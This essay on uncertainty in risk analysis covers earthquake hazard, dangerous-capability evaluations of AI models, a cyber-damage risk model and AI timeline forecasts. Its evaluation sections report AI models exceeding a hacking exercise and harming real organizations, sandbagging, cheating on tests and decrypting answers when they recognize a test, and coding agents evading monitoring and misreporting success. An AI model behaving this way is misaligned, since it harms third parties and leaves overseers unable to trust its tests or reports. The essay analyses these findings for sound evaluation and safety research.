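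Other critics object to drawing the unknowns at random at all. *Defining Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Kaizer, 2020) includes an email exchange in which the risk analyst Scott Ferson argues that nested simulation "dangerously confounds" the two kinds of uncertainty. He asks how to handle two quantities when only their upper and lower limits are known. For example, two repair bills might each fall somewhere between $0 and $10 million. A simulation that draws each bill independently and evenly from its range gives only a 2 percent chance that the total exceeds $18 million. But nothing the analyst knows rules out a total of $20 million or makes it unlikely, so Ferson would report an interval from $0 to $20 million.

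In the same exchange, Ullrika Sahlin replies that experts can express missing knowledge as a subjective probability, and make it imprecise if they have reservations about it. This seems the better approach when experts have some evidence, because an interval doesn't reflect it. If the seismologists have good reasons to favor the quiet model, a range of "2.5 to 22 percent" leaves those reasons out. But Ferson is right that assuming unknowns are independent can make the worst outcomes look much too unlikely, as with the steps in Bates's forecast.

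### Asking experts what research would change

The spread between the curves shows how far the estimate would move if research settled which model is right. Real studies are seldom that conclusive, so an expert can instead predict their own future estimate after a particular study or a certain number of years. Bayesians call this prediction a "pre-posterior distribution". The U.S. Climate Change Science Program gives the example of someone who sees an even chance that the world will warm by more than 1°C by 2020. An interviewer could ask what probability this person expects to give after five more years of data and research.

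Suppose geologists can dig trenches across the faults near the plant, and that this will identify the right model 80 percent of the time, whichever model is right. The present estimate for shaking above 0.2 g is 8.4 percent. The trenches have a 62 percent chance of pointing to the quiet model, which would lower the estimate to 4.4 percent, and a 38 percent chance of pointing to the active model, which would raise it to 15 percent. The weighted average of the two results must still be 8.4 percent, because if the panel could predict that the estimate would rise on average, it should raise the estimate today.

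This answer is more informative than the label "epistemic" because it includes the name of the study and how far the estimate is likely to move. That is true whether or not anyone calls the faults random.

Morgan and Keith (1995), in *Subjective judgements by climate experts*, used questions of this kind to interview climate scientists. Their results also show why a single headline number can be misleading. All but one of the experts largely agreed about climate sensitivity, which scientists had discussed for years. They disagreed much more about a closely related quantity, the temperature difference between the poles and the equator, with some differing on whether it would grow or shrink.

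The experts were not very hopeful that research would reduce their uncertainty, and some thought it could increase it. Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues asked climate scientists a similar question for a 2010 study, and most expected only modest reductions.

Experts' predictions about research deserve some weight, but they can be wrong. Anyone who in 2010 expected little progress on climate sensitivity would have been too pessimistic, since the IPCC narrowed its estimated range in 2021.

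The trenches could also leave the panel less certain, even though it would know more about the faults. The panel starts out 70 percent sure of the quiet model. There is a 38 percent chance that the trenches will point to the active model, and the panel would then be only 63 percent sure of that one.

However, someone whose probabilities are consistent can't expect the variance to grow *on average*. An expert who does expect this believes their present range is too narrow and should widen it now. The question is therefore also a good check on overconfidence. For example, an expert might have given a range that assumes the standard models are roughly right, while suspecting that new data will reveal a process they all leave out. Experts sometimes give much wider ranges when an interviewer tells them to include surprises.

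Modelers have tried to answer the same question without consulting experts. *Predicting future uncertainty constraints on global warming projections* (2016) treated climate model output as past and future measurements, and calculated how quickly such measurements would narrow the projections. It estimated that by 2029, just maintaining the existing network of temperature stations could remove more than half of the uncertainty about warming in the 2040s. Most of the experts were far less optimistic. However, the method probably overstates how much research can reduce uncertainty, because the simulated measurements come from the same group of models as the projections and can't reveal a mistake that all of them share.

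Despite this precedent, the U.S. Climate Change Science Program advises against using pre-posterior distributions in public. Most people find them hard to think about, and readers often confuse them with other kinds of uncertainty about probabilities. This is a problem for anyone who wants to publish such predictions in an AI evaluation. But the advice concerns full distributions, and a sentence such as "digging trenches would probably change this estimate to about 4 or 15 percent" is much easier to understand.

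Elicitors could also check these predictions by interviewing the same experts again. In 2010, Bamber and Aspinall (2013) asked 26 leading experts about the future of the polar ice sheets, and they repeated the eleven main questions two years later. In the second survey, they also asked the experts whether their judgments had changed significantly. If elicitors asked in the first round how much each expert expected their judgments to change, they could use the second round to see whose predictions were right. Over several rounds, they could score experts on their predictions about research much as Cooke scores them on test questions.

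## Uncertainty in dangerous-capability evaluations

Unlike seismologists, people who test AI models can repeat the event they are studying as often as their budget allows, which quickly removes some of their uncertainty. But getting from a test result to a claim about risk takes several steps, and repeating the test reduces the uncertainty in only one of them.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model would help criminals break into company networks. The developer lets the model attack a practice network 100 times, and it gets in 3 times. The table shows the steps from that result to a claim about risk. Its times and costs are rough guesses for an organization that already runs such tests.

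| Step | Kind of uncertainty | What would reduce it | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 runs to a success rate | Epistemic for the rate, aleatory for the next run | More runs | Days, but halving the error takes four times the runs |
| From this network to others | Mostly epistemic | New and different tasks | Weeks or months of expert work |
| From the score to the model's full ability | Epistemic | Better tools and more effort by testers | Weeks of skilled work |
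| From the test to real use | Mostly epistemic | Comparison with records of real use | Days or weeks for those with access to the records |
| From ability to harm | Epistemic, aleatory and choice | Trials with people, records of incidents | Months, and often the highest cost |

### Three successes in 100 runs

The developer's best estimate of the success rate is 3 percent, with a standard 95 percent interval of about 0.6 to 8.5 percent. If the true rate were 0.6 percent, the model would succeed three or more times in about 2.5 percent of such tests. If it were 8.5 percent, three or fewer successes would be equally rare.

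If another 900 runs gave the same rate, the interval would narrow to between 2.0 and 4.3 percent. At $50 a run, they would cost $45,000, and the developer could finish them in days by running many at once. The developer still wouldn't know whether the next run would succeed.

The randomness that remains in any single attempt offers little protection, because attackers can repeat their attempts too. If attempts are independent and each has a 3 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 95 percent (1 − 0.97^100). For a persistent attacker, uncertainty about the success rate matters more than this randomness, because that chance is 45 percent if the rate is 0.6 percent and 99.99 percent if it is 8.5 percent.

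Now suppose the model had failed in every one of 300 runs. If its true success rate were 1 percent, this would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300), so the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 1 percent. In general, the upper limit after no successes is about 3 divided by the number of runs. A limit of 1 percent gives little reassurance if somebody has time for 1,000 attempts. Lowering it to 0.001 percent would take 300,000 runs without a success, or $15 million at $50 per run.

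The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation can vary between runs. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network and let it use the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. That is 21 percent, with an interval from 10 to 36 percent. At that rate, AISI would have had about a 31 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong if it had stopped after five runs.

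Incidents can delay more runs, as can computing time. AISI reported an incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It could not resume most evaluation work until around the start of October, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026).

A published percentage is hard to interpret without the number of scenarios tested. Suppose a developer reports that a new model broke out of a closed-off test environment in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for the previous model and 40 percent for the one before that. The 3.1 percent could mean 1 scenario in 32, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.1 to 16 percent, or 31 in 1,000, with an interval from 2.1 to 4.4 percent. The improvement on the oldest model would be clear even with 32 scenarios per model, but it would take about 60,000 per model to show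 that the gap between 3.1 and 3.3 percent was unlikely to be due to chance.

Evaluators often leave intervals out. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, reviewed evaluations of AI hiring tools and found no estimate of variability for 75 percent of the results. Hiring is very different from cyberattacks, but adding an interval takes very little work in either field. Developers sometimes mention statistical error in words in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes a slightly lower score on election integrity as "within the margin of error".

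### The choice of tasks

The developer's 100 runs all used one practice network, so they are little evidence of how the model would do against other networks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the abilities of current AI "jagged" because leading systems succeed at some hard tasks and fail at others that look simpler. Testing the model on different networks could therefore give a very different score.

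Suppose the developer builds 20 practice networks and runs the model five times on each, and 20 of the 100 runs succeed. If all the runs were independent, the standard error would be 4 percentage points. But some networks are easier for the model than others. If those differences account for 60 percent of the variance, the variance of the average score is

0.2 × 0.8 × (0.6 / number of networks + 0.4 / number of runs)

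and the standard error is 7.4 points. If the developer can afford 1,000 runs and spends them all on the same 20 networks, the error falls only to 7.0 points. Five runs on each of 200 networks would reduce it to 2.3.

Evaluators who have money for more runs should usually spend some of it on new tasks. An agent's runs at the same task usually have the same result, as in the METR data that Zhao discusses, so the fifth run often adds little. Repeating old networks is tempting, however, because it takes days, while building 180 more could take skilled people months.

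METR often summarizes an agent's results as a "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the agent completes half the time. A shortage of long tasks makes the interval around this number very wide. Suppose a test includes ten tasks that take people eight hours each, and the agent completes five. Its estimated time horizon is eight hours, but the 95 percent interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 19 to 81 percent. If the agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute of human work, as Ord suggested, those two rates correspond to time horizons of about 3.3 and 27 hours. The upper limit is much further from eight hours than the lower one, so a reader who sees only the estimate may not realize how capable the agent could be.

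### The model's full ability

A model can score low because it lacks the ability or because the testers failed to bring it out. In AI research, "elicitation" means bringing out a model's abilities, not interviewing experts.

AISI once misconfigured a cyber evaluation so that nobody could solve it. Evaluators could learn nothing about the model from a score of zero on that test. Less obvious tool problems can lower a score without anyone noticing.

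Developers can estimate how much a model's score depends on the testers' effort by having another team try harder. Suppose a second team spends three weeks giving the model better hacking tools, and its success rate rises from 3 to 12 percent. The interval for the first score, 0.6 to 8.5 percent, was correct for the model with the first team's tools but a bad guide to what a skilled criminal could get out of the model. If a third team then reaches only 13 percent, the score may be leveling off. This study is slower than running more attempts, but the developer can often finish it before a release.

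Extra effort helps less if the model deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging"). AISI reported in December 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but that it had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously (summarized in CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?*, 2026). *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) cites more recent results in which models performed worse on tests that seemed to be about safety. AISI has also compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. This uncertainty is epistemic because better detection could reduce it, but a developer releasing a model in two weeks can't count on that improvement.

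Most of these errors make a model look less capable than it is, so evaluators should report the resulting score as a lower limit. But some errors inflate the score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search test and decrypted its answers. A high score in those cases doesn't show skill at finding information on the web.

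Testers can also miss what a model did. AISI used an automated monitor to look for cheating and calls its results lower-bound estimates because the monitor may overlook some attempts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a similar problem in Anthropic's search for cases where its models had broken into real systems during cyber evaluations. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but didn't include a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million more closely, and found no other cases as severe.

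### When a model suspects a test

A model that recognizes a test may act differently with real users, and more runs of the same test won't reveal this, as Young's proof implies.

Models may behave better when they think they are being tested, which would make them look safer in tests than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a summary of a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organization Apollo Research, supports this concern. Covert harmful behavior increased when models were made less aware of being in a test and decreased when they were made more aware.

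In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared tests with real use in cases where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and must decide how to respond. All six models they studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test made a large one. Giving the correct purpose and giving a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

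peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a similar experiment on a task designed to tempt models to cheat. One added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic also offers with looser safeguards as Claude Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7 percent of runs instead of 34 percent. For Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. This seems to contradict Hsu and Arnesen, but the added line hinted at what the test was measuring as well as announcing a test, which might explain the large effect. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative and such measurements expensive. It is still a good example of a cheap study that adds a different kind of data.

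A model can also behave worse because it thinks its situation isn't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI hacking exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which is sensible because the people in the original incident were real.

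Since evaluation awareness can raise or lower a score, evaluators can't add a fixed correction to every result. They have to measure the effect for each model and type of test. In 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had influenced one of the model's choices, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction.

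The correction for test awareness depends on the share of transcripts it influences. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of all transcripts, and test awareness prevents all misbehavior in the transcripts it influences. If it influences 43 percent of them, the model misbehaves in 1.75 percent of the rest (1 / 0.57), and evaluators who ignored the problem would be off by less than a factor of two. If it influences 95 percent, the model misbehaves in 20 percent of the rest. This rough calculation assumes that the two groups of transcripts are otherwise alike and that evaluators can detect every case of influence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a version of Mythos 5.2 very often considered that it might be in a test, so the larger correction may become the relevant one.

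### Rehearsing real use

Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by building tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations that users had with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the model's last reply, and had a new model write a new one. After the new model's release, they compared the predicted rates of misbehavior with the actual rates. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. In the simulated conversations, the new models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in real use.

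For kinds of misbehavior whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13. Most predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. They predicted that a behavior they call "calculator hacking" would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and it occurred 35.2 times. To find the source of their errors, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own release. They found that the biggest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments, not from changes in what users asked. Few evaluators have separated reducible uncertainty this clearly. With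 a perfect simulation of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could remove most of the worst error.

Outsiders can run a weaker version of this exercise with public data. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection and compared the rates in five models' replies with the rates in real use. Williams and colleagues found that predictions made this way were less accurate but still informative.

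After a release, evaluators can measure real use directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe evasion of monitoring and severe misrepresentation of success, each in about 2 percent of them. In a sample this large, chance alone would move a 2 percent rate by only about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. The bigger uncertainties are probably whether the severity ratings are right and whether these sessions resemble other people's.

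These methods suit behavior that turns up in ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues set their limit for detecting new misbehavior at about one conversation in 33,000. If a model helped one determined criminal among 10 million users, the rate of that misbehavior would be far below the limit, so developers still need tests where someone deliberately tries to misuse the model.

### From a score to harm

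Even if the developer knew exactly how often the model can break into networks, the harm would still depend on how much the model adds to what criminals could do without it, which researchers call "uplift".

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. To test whether a model helps with dangerous laboratory work, researchers could randomly assign novices to use either the model and the internet or the internet alone. Both groups would try a harmless task that needs similar skills, and graders who didn't know who had used the model would judge the results.

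Suppose a trial has 40 people in each group, and 10 succeed with the model and 4 without it. The difference in success rates is 15 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −1 to 31, so the trial can't rule out either no effect or a 30-point increase. With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 7 to 23 points. If each participant costs $5,000, the small trial costs $400,000 and the large one $1.6 million.

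Time may be a bigger obstacle to long trials than money. Anthropic published its system card for Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and announced the model's successor on November 9 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). At that pace, a developer would replace a model twice before a six-month trial of it ended.

Developers therefore use faster and less direct evidence. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a biology exercise from the Mythos 5.2 system card. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in another. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

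The main problem with the result of 13 out of 16 is that participants and graders were guessing what would have happened without the model, and neither group could check. Sampling error is a smaller problem, although the confidence interval runs from 54 to 96 percent. A thousand participants would narrow that interval but wouldn't make the guesses more reliable. A comparison group would help much more. The teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so the exercise may have understated what the model can do.

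Another shortcut is to compare a new model with one that the developer has already assessed. In September, Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. It reasoned that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of its weaknesses. Such a comparison takes days instead of months, but any mistake about Mythos 5.1 carries over to the assessment of Opus 5.5. Anthropic held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

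### What "could not rule out" means

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The quoted phrase means that the evidence was compatible with such help, not that the tests found it.

How worrying a "could not rule out" finding is depends on how good the test was. Suppose a developer wants to rule out a success rate of 10 percent. After 20 runs without a success, the 95 percent upper confidence limit is still about 14 percent, so the developer can't rule it out. After 300 runs of the same model without a success, it can. A developer that barely tests its models could therefore truthfully write "could not rule out" about all of them.

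The phrase justifies caution, and the companies were right to add safeguards. But it describes the evidence poorly, because it can mean that the test was too small, that it measured the wrong thing, or that the result was close to the limit. More runs would fix only the first of these. A better statement would be "we found no successes in 20 runs, which leaves success rates up to 14 percent possible, and 280 more runs would take three days".

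It also helps when developers state what they are trying to rule out. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not crossed Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, but complains that nobody outside the company knows what score would have crossed it. Readers can have a more useful argument when there is a number. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained twofold speedup as evidence that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers. Mowshowitz reports METR's estimate that AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3, which does not rule out a twofold speedup.

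Evaluations can't resolve all of the remaining uncertainty, because some of it depends on choices that people haven't made yet. These choices will determine how many criminals try to use the model and whether companies repair their networks first. Evaluators can report the success rate under stated conditions and leave those choices for risk modelers to estimate.

Developers mostly estimate the largest risks in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes headings that describe severe hidden flaws in its models' goals as "very unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The limitations it lists are mostly open questions, such as whether models have stronger hidden abilities or recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low",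 citing greater uncertainty after several incidents in which models had misbehaved during cyber evaluations.

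## Uncertainty in AI risk forecasts and risk models

An evaluation that shows an AI model can break into practice networks can't show how much damage criminals will do with the model, or when much more capable models will arrive. Risk models and forecasts give numerical estimates of both, usually with a range. The range may represent one expert's uncertainty, disagreement between experts, or random variation from year to year, and readers often can't tell which.

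### A model of damage from cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much economic damage attackers would cause each year with AI's help. It covers nine scenarios, each with its own type of attacker, target and method. In the simplest, amateurs send phishing emails to companies. In the most advanced, the best state hackers steal secrets from governments and defense companies.

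The expected yearly damage in each scenario is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. For example, if 100 criminal groups each attack 10 companies a year, 2 percent of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $500,000 in damage on average, the expected damage is $10 million a year.

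To estimate an attack's chance of success, the team divided the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, such as getting into a network and moving from one machine to another. An attack fails if any step fails, so the team multiplied together each step's chance of success, given that the previous step had succeeded.

The team linked these factors to AI through two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, with 40 tasks each. Experts learned which tasks an AI could solve and estimated each factor for attackers who had that AI. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, each a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prompted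 with a different professional background.

The last stage is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a random value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Unlike Bates's simulation, this one doesn't mix optimists' and pessimists' values in the same draw, because all the values come from one expert.

### What the simulation averages away

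The result is a second-order distribution for the expected damage per year. It includes the experts' uncertainty and their disagreements, but not random variation in the actual damage.

If the experts in the $10 million example became completely sure of all four factors, the distribution would shrink to a single value, but the actual damage in a year might still almost never be close to $10 million. This would happen if 999 in every 1,000 successful attacks cost about $100,000 and the other one cost $400 million, which also makes the average $500,000. With 20 successful attacks a year, damage would be around $2 million in about 98 percent of years and more than $400 million in the other 2 percent.

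Murray and colleagues recognize this problem. They expect damage per attack to have a fat tail, meaning that rare disasters account for much of the total, and they doubt that experts can intuitively allow for this when estimating an average. They also say that decision makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a certain amount. A nested simulation like the ones for earthquakes could estimate that probability by simulating individual years for each draw.

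The model also holds several human choices fixed. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, and it leaves out new defenses companies might adopt in response. Both assumptions are defensible for a near-term estimate, since people still get around the safeguards on leading models and the team expects attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. But the result is then an estimate of the damage if safeguards fail and defenders don't adapt. A developer considering better safeguards would want an estimate without those conditions, and the team suggests adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access.

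### Why the range grows

The team ran each scenario at three levels of AI: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI that can reliably solve every task in both sets of tests. In almost every scenario, the distribution widened as the AI became more capable.

Some of this widening could simply reflect larger expected damage. If expected damage doubles and the percentage uncertainty stays the same, the range in dollars doubles too. But when Murray and colleagues rescaled the distributions for the ransomware scenario to remove differences in size, the human experts' extreme values still moved further out at each level. This is unsurprising because nobody has seen what criminals would do with the most capable AI. These extremes also strongly affect the estimate, since a minority of very high draws pulled the mean of the human experts' distribution above its middle half.

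The simulated experts' uncertainty didn't grow in this way, and was smallest for the AI of October 2025. Their probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. This is a serious weakness because the model relies on simulated experts for eight of its nine scenarios.

In two scenarios, AI even appeared to *reduce* the expected damage. One reason is that the simulated experts thought the AI of 2025 would get in the way of skilled attackers. The other is that their ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than the ranges for attackers without AI. For quantities, the team used a distribution whose mean depends on its ends:

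mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose that without AI, the most likely number of attacks is 10, with a range from 0 to 100 and a mean of 23. A simulated expert then raises the most likely number to 12 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, and the mean falls to 12. An expert who is overconfident and gives too narrow a range can therefore cut the estimated risk by about half, even while raising the most likely number of attacks.

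Murray and colleagues also tested how much the distribution of total damage would change if one factor became known. They found that all four factors contribute about equally to the range, so one good study is unlikely to settle the matter. If the total is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, and four independent factors contribute equally on a logarithmic scale, learning one of them exactly still leaves an uncertainty of about a factor of 7, and learning two leaves a factor of 5.

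The test covers only uncertainty inside the model. It can't show how much the estimate would change if defenders adapted, or if AI enabled a type of attack outside the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues call their numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact values.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the companion paper to the cyber model, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues describe uncertainty about AI risk as largely epistemic, but expect it to last for as long as developers build AI in the current way. Both can be true because some of the causes they list are harder to remove than others. Outside researchers often lack access to the models, but a developer could grant it this week. AI also has little history to learn from, and more will accumulate only with time. Finally, nobody can yet explain in detail why a model behaves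 as it does, and it is unclear when research will change that.

### A forecast for 2027

Forecasts of AI progress are less detailed than the cyber model but get far more attention. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, reported that its forecasts had hardly changed and that it felt "somewhat more confident" in them (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not be surprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

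Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", good enough that a company would rather rely on it than on the world's best human researchers, to arrive in 2027. Their methods give different dates:

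| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Main model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line projection of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Projection of the speed-up per unit of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Projection of how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Projection of productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

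The gap of about 16 months between the earliest and latest dates is a rough measure of model uncertainty, like the spread between climate models. It probably understates that uncertainty, because several methods rely on METR's report or Anthropic's own data, and an error in either would shift their dates together.

The first method also assumes that the main model was right and that the world took one of its unlikely paths, but the model may be wrong. For example, a forecaster might have been 90 percent sure of the main model in August and given the other 10 percent to a rival model, under which the speed-up had a 50 percent chance. After seeing the speed-up, the forecaster should be only about 42 percent sure of the main model (0.9 × 0.04 against 0.1 × 0.5). Lifland and colleagues considered several ways their model could have been wrong but reached no strong conclusions.

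### Doubt and disagreement

Lifland and colleagues also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. It isn't obvious what a range of probabilities means for a single event. The update discusses the authors' individual forecasts, so the range most likely runs from the most cautious author's forecast to the most bullish author's.

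If a range is made up of different authors' estimates, its width measures their disagreement. The width would be zero if every author said 50 percent, even though each would be as unsure as possible about the outcome. Suppose half of them say 35 percent and half say 65. The total variance of the yes-or-no outcome is 0.25, and the difference between the two groups accounts for 0.0225 of it, or 9 percent. The other 91 percent is each author's own uncertainty, which combines open questions, chance and other people's choices.

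A more varied group is likely to disagree more. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute runs monthly surveys of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. Suppose one expert on such a panel expects some development in 2035 and another expects it in 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Their disagreement then accounts for half of the total variance.

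When two people give different probabilities for the same event, randomness in the event itself can't explain the difference. At least one of them lacks evidence or is starting from a worse assumption, so disagreement is a useful sign of epistemic uncertainty. Agreement is a much weaker sign of knowledge, since ten experts can all answer "some time between 2030 and 2080" without any of them knowing when the event will happen.

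A panel's published range may also leave out most of its disagreement with other forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert gives a 25 percent chance that it happens by 2039, 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 percent gives a rough overall chance of 20 percent by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050, so the date with even odds is closer to 2057 than to the headline date of 2050.

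The AI Futures Project therefore gives a higher chance for the next 13 months than the median expert gives for the next 13 years. Its definition is also arguably harder to meet, since the institute only requires AI that beats 90 percent of professionals at 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. Timing explains some of the gap, because the panel answered in April and May, months before METR's report. But people who have read the report also disagree. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects reactions that include the researcher Paul Christiano's warning of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030, and many skeptics' views.

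A published percentage sometimes measures something other than the probability of the event. In an early survey, the institute asked what percentage of panelists would say at the end of 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert answered 23 percent. The institute first described this as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid could have given nearly the same answer.

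### "No substantial deliberate slowdown"

Lifland and colleagues' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast of AI that beats top experts presumably assumes the same, although they don't repeat it there. A forecast with this condition doesn't give the overall probability that such AI will arrive, because companies and governments could choose to slow down.

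Suppose two readers agree about the technology, and both give the AI a 50 percent chance of arriving without a slowdown and a 10 percent chance with one. If the first reader thinks a slowdown is 20 percent likely, their overall probability of arrival should be 42 percent. If the second thinks it is 60 percent likely, theirs should be 26 percent.

Making the forecast conditional on no substantial slowdown is a good way to handle choice uncertainty, and climate scientists do the same when they project warming for each emissions scenario. It is especially suitable here because the forecasters want to influence the choice. They call a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development "incredibly urgent". If the forecast persuades governments to act, the predicted AI won't arrive on time, and that wouldn't show that the forecast was wrong. However, a forecast with a vague exception is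 hard to score. The forecasters should say in advance whether, for example, a three-month delay for safety tests would count as a substantial slowdown. It would also help to add a second probability for a world where a substantial slowdown happens.

An unconditional forecast has to include a guess about politics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also covers the question of when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model, which is almost entirely a matter of choice.

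Forecasters seem to be worse at political and social questions about AI than at technical ones. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier essay by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, and found that its technical forecasts held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that, in a survey on AI in 2025, forecasters were about right on average about test scores but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. One essay and one survey aren't much evidence. But Nardo is probably right that politics will increasingly determine how AI turns out. If so, forecasts could become less accurate even as people understand the technology better.

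### Research or waiting

Some of the uncertainty in the 2027 forecast is about present facts that somebody could investigate now. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suspects that much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from having more computing power for experiments. Anthropic could test this by checking its records to see how closely progress has followed computing power and the use of AI, respectively. If computing power explains more than METR assumed, the factor of 1.7 is too high.

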